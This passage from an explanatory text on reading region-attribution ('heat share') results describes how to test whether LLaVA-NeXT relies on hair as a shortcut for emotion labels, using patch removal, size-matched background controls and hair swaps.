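| Low | Large | The classifier relies on the region, but its region share doesn't show this | Check heat share and evidence against the label; repeat with another kind of edit |
| Low | Small | There is no sign that the classifier relies on the region | Cover it together with other regions |

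Backgrounds are especially likely to have a low share but a large effect, because region share doesn't account for their size. A background also has more pixels to change than the face, so researchers should repeat the edit on a piece of background no larger than the face before comparing the two regions.

In the Cambridge study, hair's average share was below the flat-map baseline for every label, which puts it in one of the two low-share rows. Dogan and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-NeXT uses hair as a shortcut, and they could still be right if changing the hair had a large effect. To test this, researchers could leave out the patches that cover the hair, separately leave out the same number of background patches in a similar shape, and compare the scores of the word "happiness". Swapping long hair for short hair on the same person would test the gender explanation more directly, because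 the region would still contain hair.
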